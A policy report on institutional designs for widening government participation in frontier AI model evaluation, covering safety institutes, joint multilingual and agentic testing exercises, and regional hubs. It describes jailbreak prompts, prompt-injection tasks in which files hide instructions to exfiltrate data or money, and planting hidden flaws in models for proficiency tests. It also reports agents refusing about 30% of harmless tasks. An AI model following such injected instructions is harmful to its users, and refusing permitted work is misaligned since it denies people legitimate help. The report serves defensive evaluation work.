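# Institutional designs for bringing more governments into the evaluation of frontier AI models

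## Which governments test frontier models now, and what wider participation would change

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States, build them, and people in nearly every country use them. A few governments examine the models' capabilities, risks and safeguards before public release, a process called pre-deployment evaluation. An AI safety institute usually runs these evaluations. The term covers any government body, whatever its name, that tests advanced AI models and develops testing methods. Britain launched the first one in November 2023.

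Most governments take no part in testing frontier models. They learn about a new model when everyone else does, from the developer's announcement and whatever the testing institutes publish. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, argued in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that because companies deploy advanced AI systems globally, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". How practical that is depends on what an evaluation involves.

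### From agreement to publication

In October 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, described its working methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The steps below follow that account, though some details will have changed since.

AISI cannot test every model, so it picks those most likely to have harmful capabilities. It considers, among other factors, how much computing power went into training a model and how widely the developer plans to make it available (*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, 2024). The developer must then agree to the testing, because it is voluntary in Britain and the United States.

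Testers want more access than a paying customer gets. AISI asks for the version of the model headed for release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. Testers need this access because, if a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, they learn very little about what it could reveal to a determined user who gets past the refusal. The institute also wants regular conversations with the company's engineers and a look at the company's own test results. The depth of access varies considerably, from the model's outputs alone to its internal workings.

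The test tasks should exist before the model arrives. Staff begin with a risk model, a worked-out path from some capability (writing code, say) to some real harm (an attack on a power grid). Then they write tasks that measure progress along the path. UK AISI uses four main kinds:

- Question sets, which cover a lot of ground cheaply but resemble real use only loosely.
- Agent tasks, in which the model gets software tools and works through many steps by itself. A common format is "capture the flag", where it must find a hidden string of text on a target computer.
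- Expert red teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help out of the model or to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with existing tools such as a search engine.

The institute also writes and reviews its scoring rules and a draft of the final report in advance, which it calls preregistration. Testers often get the model close to its release date, and settling the method early helps avoid disputes in the last week.

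AISI set out three tiers of testing, which it described as an ideal rather than a settled routine. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If something looks worrying, a second round adds manual work and some expert red teaming, which takes another week or two. A large jump in capability calls for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. Throughout, testers work on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best by adjusting its instructions, giving it tools or letting it try repeatedly. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The institute keeps separate sets of tasks for practice and measurement, because practising on the test questions would inflate the results.

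Human experts grade some answers, and a second language model grades others using a rubric that experts wrote. Staff first check the model's grades against human ones. A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so staff compare it with the scores of people of known skill or of earlier models.

UK AISI reports to the developer, if possible before release, so that the company has time to repair a weak safeguard. It has no power beyond that. It does not certify any model as "safe", offers its feedback without warranty, and takes no responsibility for the decision to release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the British government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute thought might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan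 mentioned procurement law and existing protections against chemical and biological incidents, but no power to stop a release.

In the last step, UK AISI publishes what it called "a select portion" of its results. These have included its 2026 findings on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It keeps its methods confidential because a developer that knew the tests could prepare for them. A government outside the process can read the published findings, but it cannot tell what the unpublished evaluations found or, in some cases, that they took place.

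### Who does this today

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models. It is a small unit in the Department of Commerce. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five major labs, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

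The American agreements give government evaluators extensive access to frontier models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts.

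The US centre is small, and its position has become less certain. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that it is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

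Britain's institute has more money but no more legal force. Narayan told Parliament that it had tested over 30 models by October 2025, all "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among "only a handful" of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This access can lapse because the institute cannot compel any company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They write that access took 17 days to return in autumn 2026 after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back from Britain. By mid-October the institute was testing current models again, including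 Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

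So far the Office has made modest use of this power. Its first formal step was to send developers requests for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One batch covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, the Office can go further and evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered falls short. Staffing may limit that testing more than the Office's legal powers do. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

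### The Network, and why membership is not access

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024 with ten founding members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

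The longer name describes the Network's work fairly well. Members compare methods, and in joint testing exercises several of them have divided up the work of testing a model. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators in July 2026, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping proper logs. This work is useful, especially for a new institute that would otherwise repeat others' mistakes.

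The Network does not give its members access to unreleased models. Access comes from agreements between individual institutes and companies or, in the EU, from a statute. The clearest evidence concerns Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter from UK AISI, which relayed Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model at its release. Nine of the Network's ten members, including its coordinator at the time, are outside the United States.

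### Three things that "participation" can mean

Proposals to involve more governments often use the one word for quite different things.

A government may want to see test results, which would give it findings that the public gets later or not at all. It could then warn its hospitals and banks or change what its ministries buy. It would also have to trust the choice of tests and the skill of the people who ran them.

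A government may instead want to take part in testing, with its own staff writing tasks, running them and reading the transcripts. This teaches staff how evaluations work, so they can judge how much to rely on a score. It can also make results harder to suppress. Critics of CAISI's new closeness to the White House told the Associated Press they feared that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. A second team from another country, with its own copy of the data, would provide some protection against that.

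The most ambitious form of participation is deciding what is tested. UK AISI chose its priorities (misuse, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards) by asking where the potential harm was greatest and where a government had expertise to add. CAISI concentrates on national security. These are sensible choices for Britain and the United States, but a government mainly worried about bad medical advice in a language that few developers check will gain little from more hacking test results, even if it receives them promptly.

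These forms of participation can't be ranked from least to most involved. A visiting official could spend a year running tests designed by others, while a ministry that never works with a model directly could, if the host agreed, supply the tasks and decide how to score them.

None of the three would give a government a veto over a release. Even the British institute has no veto after years of access, and the EU's powers come from its own law and the size of its market. A newcomer can gain information, time to prepare, skilled staff and some influence over the questions evaluators ask.

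### Five designs and four tests

Five designs could widen the circle, and they differ mainly in what moves: people, money, machines or information.

A pooled testing team is a standing team that several states staff and fund to test models on behalf of all of them. A developer would deal with one counterpart instead of ten. The Network's joint exercises are the nearest precedent, though the members disperse after each one.

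A regional evaluation hub is a single institute that the states of a region share. It suits countries that could not each recruit enough specialists but might be able to do so together. The EU's AI Office is the closest existing example, but there is a large difference: it enforces a law that its member states share.

On secondment, a government employee works temporarily at another institution, in this case an institute that already has access to models. The employee learns by doing the work and takes the skill home. Britain and the United States provided for this as early as April 2024, in an agreement that, according to AISI, covered "expert talent transfers" as well as joint testing and shared access to models.

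Sharing evaluation compute would help institutes that cannot afford to run tests. Richer states or companies would supply them with the processors, cloud credits and paid model queries that testing requires. A shortage of compute can distort results as well as limit them. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, so an institute on a small budget may conclude that a model is less capable than it is.

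In the least demanding design, institutes that test models would share their findings with governments that do not, without giving them access to the models. Someone would still have to decide what to withhold. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but hold back details that could help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons or working methods for bypassing a safeguard.

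Each design has to meet four requirements, and the first is security. Evaluators handle unreleased models, trade secrets and instructions for causing harm. UK AISI limits each project to a named list of people and uses code names for both the company and the exercise. The security of any design depends on how many more people, offices and computers would hold such material, and how well the new participants could protect it.

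Bringing in more governments takes money, and governments differ widely in what they will spend, as the gap between the American and British budgets shows. It also takes time from the few people who are good at evaluating frontier models, whether they work for the newcomer, the host institute or the developer. A design that seems to require little from the joining government may require a lot from whoever has to train its staff.

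Developer acceptance means that the company would agree to the arrangement and that its home government (that of the country where the company is based) would allow it. Where access is voluntary, either can block the arrangement by refusing.

Meaningful voice is influence over what is tested, how it is tested, and what is published, not just being present or credited. It is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, because a joint report listing ten governments looks much the same whether all ten shaped it or only one did. A better sign is whether a newcomer can get a task added or a finding published when the host would prefer otherwise.

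## Joint testing exercises and a standing multinational team

No pooled testing team exists yet, so the evidence for one comes mainly from three joint exercises that members of the Network have run since November 2024.

### The case for testing together

Good evaluators are scarce, and no government employs every kind it needs. Judging whether a model's answer is dangerous may take a chemist, a hacking specialist or a native speaker of Telugu. Singapore's institute was able to run a safety test in ten languages in 2025 because other governments supplied people who could read the answers.

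Governments that test together can also catch each other's mistakes, which a team from one country could easily miss. In that exercise, Canada's annotators found a problem with a prompt meant to test whether a model would help a user misuse copyrighted work. The prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Copyright in Eliot's work ended in Canada in 2016, so the request was lawful for Canadian users and the test didn't work for them.

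Joint findings should also be harder to dismiss. If the US alone calls a Chinese model unsafe, or the EU alone criticises an American one, the developer can blame trade policy. The developer would struggle to make that claim about nine governments with different commercial interests.

### The pilot and the language exercise

Network members ran a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to make claims that a supplied document did not support. These were tests of general ability, meant to show whether several institutes could run the same evaluation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one lesson from the Network's early work is that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

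In February 2025 members ran a larger exercise, with strands on languages and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand. Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, to see whether safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English.

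The test set had 699 English prompts in five categories. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, which use trick instructions to get round a model's safeguards. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. Native speakers checked the machine translations.

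Singapore's institute ran the prompts on both models. A third model assessed whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators at the participating institutes then scored the answers, and their scores overrode the third model's wherever the two differed.

On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. English usually did slightly better than the other languages, which all scored within roughly 10 to 15% of it. Results were weakest for jailbreaking, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. Unusually, English scored below the best other language on privacy, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

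The published results do not show which model received which score. A ministry choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 would learn that one scored about 11 points higher than the other, but not which one. Perhaps anonymity made it easier for nine governments to publish together, but it withheld the information most useful to readers.

The more lasting result concerns scoring. Using a model as judge is much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of answers, so a testing team would like to rely on one. How far it can do so depends on the language:

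| Language | Answers on which the judge model and human annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common problem was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice with some legal caveats. The judge accepted the answer because of the caveats, but the human annotator rejected it because the advice was detailed enough to count as help.

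The low disagreement rate for Cantonese probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is, because Canada's team translated only privacy and intellectual property prompts into Cantonese. Jailbreaking prompts produced the most disagreement in every non-English language where members tested them. The whole table also rests on a single run and a small number of annotators per language, so a gap of a point or two means little. But in Japanese, a team that trusted the judge would have got nearly one answer in five wrong by human standards.

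### The agent exercise

In July 2025 the same nine members moved on to testing agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of this work, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

The fraud and leakage strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so nothing they did affected real accounts. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. Tasks in another group, used only to test for leakage, contained a trap or an ambiguity. For example, an agent might have to post a set of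 tweets, one of which included a password.

Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Members tested two anonymous models, a larger one with closed weights (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). Two other models acted as judges, and human annotators again made the final decisions.

Model A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of about 23%. The pass rate measures competence as well as safety, so these figures are not directly comparable with the better-looking ones from the language exercise. An agent failed a task if it committed fraud, but also if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

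The judges did worse than before. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. According to UK AISI, the averages were about 23% and 28%. In most categories, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judge had little trouble with Kiswahili in the language exercise, so an institute can't assume that a judge that works for conversation will also work for agents. The judges were generally too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human annotators.

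In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models, called E and F, on the same 119 hacking tasks. Forty came from Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges, and 79 from an easier set called InterCode. The agents made ten attempts at each task. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score.

Most of them had little effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) hardly helped, even though Model E had used up its budget on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Chance also had a large effect on the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, so a test with only one attempt per task could have given quite different results.

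The published accounts disagree about another setting, temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse as temperature rose, while UK AISI attributes the decline to Model F. One account probably has the labels swapped. Catching small errors like this is one of the main reasons to have several institutes look at the same work.

There is no sign that any of the three exercises tested an unreleased model. The models in the pilot and the language strand were already public, and the cybersecurity strand used open-source models. Model A is anonymous, and UK AISI describes the set only as a mix of open-weight and closed-weight models. AISI mentions no later exercise in its account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Governments have therefore shown that they can test models together, but they have not shown that they can do so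 before release.

### What a permanent team would add

A permanent team could keep its tasks secret. The joint exercises relied heavily on public benchmarks, and members put the language prompts in an open repository. That helps other researchers, but it also lets developers prepare their models for the tests. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks with the US government, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need tests that models have not been exposed to. Ten governments could not safely share such tests by emailing spreadsheets for each project. They would need shared storage that only a few people could open.

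A permanent team could also work faster, because it would already have its tasks, translations and scoring rules and would have settled in advance who signs the report. Members ran the language exercise in February 2025 and published the report in June. That pace is reasonable for research on methods but too slow when a developer hands over a model shortly before release.

Institutional memory is a weaker argument for a permanent secretariat than it seems, because members already carry lessons from one exercise to the next without one. After the language exercise, for example, they added a second judge model and kept the judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheet to avoid swaying the annotators.

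To set up the team, member states would have to decide who employs the staff, where they work and how each government pays its share. They would need an agreement with every developer whose models they wanted to test. They would also have to decide how to handle disagreements about findings. If publication required unanimity, any government could block an awkward result, and the team would lose much of the independence that justified creating it. A better rule would let a majority publish and dissenters attach their reasons.

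### Proposals for a permanent body

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed proposal in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They saw a coordination problem between developers, outside evaluators and regulators, who would all have to deal with one another separately. For example, five developers, six evaluators and ten regulators could form 140 pairs across the three groups, but they would need only 21 relationships if they all worked through one central body.

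The paper also argued that evaluators working with frontier developers seemed to concentrate on extreme risks and neglect others, such as widespread economic harm or human rights violations. A consortium could set priorities across the field, delegate evaluations and accredit the organisations that ran them.

However, the plan leaves governments out of the consortium. Its members would be developers and independent evaluators, and regulators would deal with it from outside. A government that took no part would still depend on tests chosen by others. Membership would make developers more likely to cooperate, but they would then belong to the body that organises tests of their own products. A version for governments would need to add states as members and keep developers out of scoring decisions.

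Others have proposed an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar in 2023. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for international oversight. Støre likened their proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

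The appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is more cautious than the comparison suggests. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, in which qualified independent evaluators have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

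The text does not specify whether enabling verification means running tests or accrediting others to run them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the call neither creates a UN agency nor defines the thresholds. Stubb has also left the form open. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, he told Politico that he preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN but did not want people to reject the idea merely because it came under the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the next G20 presidency would take up the idea.

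Press reports differ on how many countries signed, and some give the number as 22. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries took part at launch. Two of them were Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Five of the Network's ten members were represented: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent.

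On 9 November 2026, France led a second initiative, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, also signed and agreed to permit some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories also promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, as Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reported. This goes further than the September call in that some of the companies that would have to open their models have signed it. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*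 (2026).

The absence of the United States and China would matter more for an AI agency than the choice between the UN and the G20. The IAEA's inspectors work under agreements that give them a legal right to enter facilities, and they can count and weigh what they find. Without the United States and China, an AI agency would have no legal right to enter the facilities of most frontier developers. It could write standards and test whatever was publicly available, which the Network can already do.

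### One body or several

Konstantinos Komaitis, who works on internet governance, has argued against a single overseer. He thinks that connected national and regional bodies would do better.

The American centre's troubles in 2026 support his argument, because Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office kept working. If the world had relied on a single evaluator, similar trouble there would have left no one to continue the work. The joint exercises also support his argument. Canada's copyright correction came from people who knew Canadian law, and a central office would need a very large staff to match that knowledge across dozens of countries.

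Political considerations also favor a network over an agency. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. Governments that hold this view may join a network but refuse to join an agency.

But connecting national bodies does not give them models to test, as the Network's members outside the United States found with Mythos 5.1. A looser arrangement also gives members little reason to say publicly that a partner institute's tests are poor, and no authority to make it improve. Over time governments might trust only the two or three institutes they already know, and the others would have no real role.

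A single agency would have the same access problem unless the developers' home governments agreed to it, so that objection isn't decisive. A central body does have an advantage in quality control, because someone has to check the evaluators' work and a network of equals is badly placed to do it. The central body could do this without running every test itself.

### Laboratories that must keep passing a test

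The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the global treaty banning these weapons, has its own inspectors but sends samples that need off-site analysis to designated laboratories, most of which belong to national institutions. The treaty requires at least two of these laboratories to analyse each sample, so no single country's laboratory decides the result.

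To join the list and stay on it, laboratories need an accredited quality system and must take part in regular proficiency tests. In each test, they have 15 days to identify chemicals in samples whose contents only the organisers know. To stay on the list, a laboratory must have at least two A grades and one B in its three most recent tests. It fails a test if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there. A laboratory that falls short can lose its designation until its results improve.

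AI institutes could adopt much of this without access to any unreleased model. An organiser could take an open-weight model and train it to have a hidden flaw, such as a willingness to help with fraud when the user writes in Hindi. Each institute would get a copy and a deadline for reporting what it found. Institutes that found the flaw without reporting false ones would join a public list. A developer or a foreign ministry could then trust results from institutes in Nairobi and London for the same reason, because both had passed the same test. An easier test would cover only scoring, with every institute marking the same transcripts.

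The comparison has limits. Chemists can establish whether a sample contains a chemical, but annotators in the agent exercise could not always agree whether a task was harmful. They debated, for instance, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Organisers can plant a flaw so that they know the right answer, but this tests only whether institutes can find that kind of flaw. Models also change quickly, so a pass from two years ago would be weak evidence of an institute's skill with current agents.

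Few laboratories in Africa or Latin America have qualified for the OPCW's list, since qualifying takes costly equipment and years of practice. A proficiency test for AI would probably also qualify mainly institutes that are already strong at first. To include more governments, the organisers would need to pair the test with training and let institutes qualify for one kind of work at a time. Kenya's institute, for example, could seek designation for fraud tests in Kiswahili well before it had a team to test for biological weapons risks.

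### Cost

Joint testing takes a lot of people. The report on the language exercise lists 46 contributors, and the one on the agent exercise lists 70. Most presumably worked on the projects part-time, but they came from institutes with few people to spare.

Reading the outputs takes up much of that effort. A language with the full set of 699 prompts produced almost 1,400 answers from the two models. The agent exercise had far fewer tasks but produced 312 records per language, each containing the agent's reasoning, actions and final output. Better judge models would reduce the amount of reading, but current ones are least reliable in some of the languages where qualified annotators may be hardest to find. A team that wanted to cover Telugu or Kiswahili properly would therefore still have to pay people to read the outputs.

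A permanent team would cost more. If ten states split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million a year for a team the size of the American centre, or about $8 million for one the size of Britain's institute, based on budget figures from the Associated Press. Equal shares are unlikely, because Kenya will not pay as much as Germany, and the larger contributors will probably expect more control.

The shortage of experts would continue for at least the early years, even with ample funding. The permanent team would recruit from the same small group that now staffs the national institutes, and every senior evaluator who moved would leave a gap at home. Britain could lose more from this than a country with no institute. A yearly proficiency test on open-weight models would cost far less, since it needs only a small group of organisers and leaves the evaluators where they are. Its results would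 also show which institutes have people good enough to staff a permanent team.

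## Regional evaluation hubs

A proficiency test doesn't help a country that has nobody to take it, and many countries are in that position. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) draws on a responsible AI index covering 41 African countries. In 30 of them, the index's researchers found no evidence of any work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability by the government or anyone else. They stopped collecting data in November 2023, so the count is probably out of date, but in 2025 there was still no dedicated AI safety institute in any African country. Countries without their own institute could share a regional evaluation hub.

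### The case for a shared institute

Supporters of regional hubs mostly begin with the shortage of staff. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build a sophisticated evaluation institute, given how much they differ in institutional capacity and digital infrastructure. She proposes that they pool their experts instead. Pooling might also be quicker. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, note that plans for national AI governance often span a year or two. A regional group could start at once with the African specialists who already work on AI safety.

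Neighbouring countries also tend to share languages. People speak Kiswahili in several East African states, so one group of annotators could serve them all. Local speakers know what a translated test would miss. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A midwife from the region would know to test whether a model understands the phrase, since a model that takes it literally could miss an emergency.

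Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, argue that a realistic estimate of how much AI helps criminals must account for how the scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos operate. Rich countries have their own reasons to want tests that reflect this. Americans lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these networks in 2023, and anyone can paste in a Thai prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend partnerships with existing institutes, including Singapore's, rather than a new hub, though their argument would support either.

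Supporters also expect governments in a region to bargain better together than alone. Segun and colleagues propose an annual African Union forum that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states, though the companies and their home governments would decide how much to concede.

The argument from shared conditions is weaker for larger regions. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub, which builds language resources for AI, works on about 50 of them, according to Digital Watch. The African proposals are all for continent-wide hubs. A hub for East Africa alone would have a more manageable job but fewer experts to recruit.

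### Who would own, staff and direct a hub

Three African proposals and one network belonging to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) come closest to a regional hub. One of the African proposals relies on the Africa AI Council, started in 2025 by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries.

| Body | Owner | Staff | Who would choose the tests | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
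| African AI Safety Institute (Segun and colleagues) | Not specified | A central institute working with scholars and policy experts across Africa; no numbers | Not specified | A proposal |
| Regional safety and security task force (Wiaterek and colleagues) | Africa AI Council | Experts at one or more host institutions | Depends on how much autonomy the Council grants | The Council, but no announced task force |
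| African Union safety institute (Orembo) | African Union | Experts pooled from across the continent | Not specified, but civil society groups would take part | A proposal |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | ASEAN's member states | A secretariat in Kuala Lumpur | No testing programme of its own announced | A declaration and a chosen location |

Segun and colleagues want their institute to test AI models developed in Africa, study regional risks and advise governments. They also want it to evaluate frontier models, but only once it has secured enough computing power. They do not give a budget.

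Wiaterek and colleagues have the most practical plan for getting started. The Council would first convene a working group to agree on a regional position and represent Africa at international meetings. It would then set up the permanent task force, perhaps at an existing research organisation such as the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute. As countries built their own safety units, the task force would become a forum for those units to share what they had learned. The hub would therefore do much of its testing in the early years, when the region has the fewest evaluators.

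Both proposed owners could have a conflict of interest. The Africa AI Council exists mainly to help African economies profit from AI, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation. A safety team inside the council might find it hard to publish a result that discouraged investment. An African Union institute would have a broader mandate, but it would answer to 55 governments, some of which use AI in ways that it ought to examine. Segun and colleagues report activists' fears about police facial recognition in Uganda and surveillance cameras in Zimbabwe. Orembo's plan to involve civil society groups would help with this if those groups could propose tests and see the results.

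Southeast Asian governments have gone further, at least in formal agreements. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network in October 2025. According to US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025), it covers best practice, research, capacity building and work with outside partners, including industry. Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) quotes Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, describing the network's job as cooperation on "capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures". Participation is voluntary and creates no binding duties, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

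Progress has been slow. In July 2026, nine months after the declaration, ASEAN's secretary-general said that the bloc would formally establish the network by the end of the year (ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026)). In February, Gobind argued that safety bodies have to outlast the governments that create them and need some means of enforcement, or their standards will be strong only "on paper", according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The network's terms are voluntary and provide no means of enforcement.

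Testing in the region may develop through national institutes instead. Singapore already has one, and Malaysia announced its own in 2026. The Malaysian institute will carry out safety assessments and red teaming, and the government hopes the institute will make Malaysia a regional hub, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. A national institute that serves its neighbours is quicker to create than a jointly owned one, but Malaysia would choose the tests. Outside funders could also influence the tests. A text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promises closer work with ASEAN on testing, benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an "ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing".

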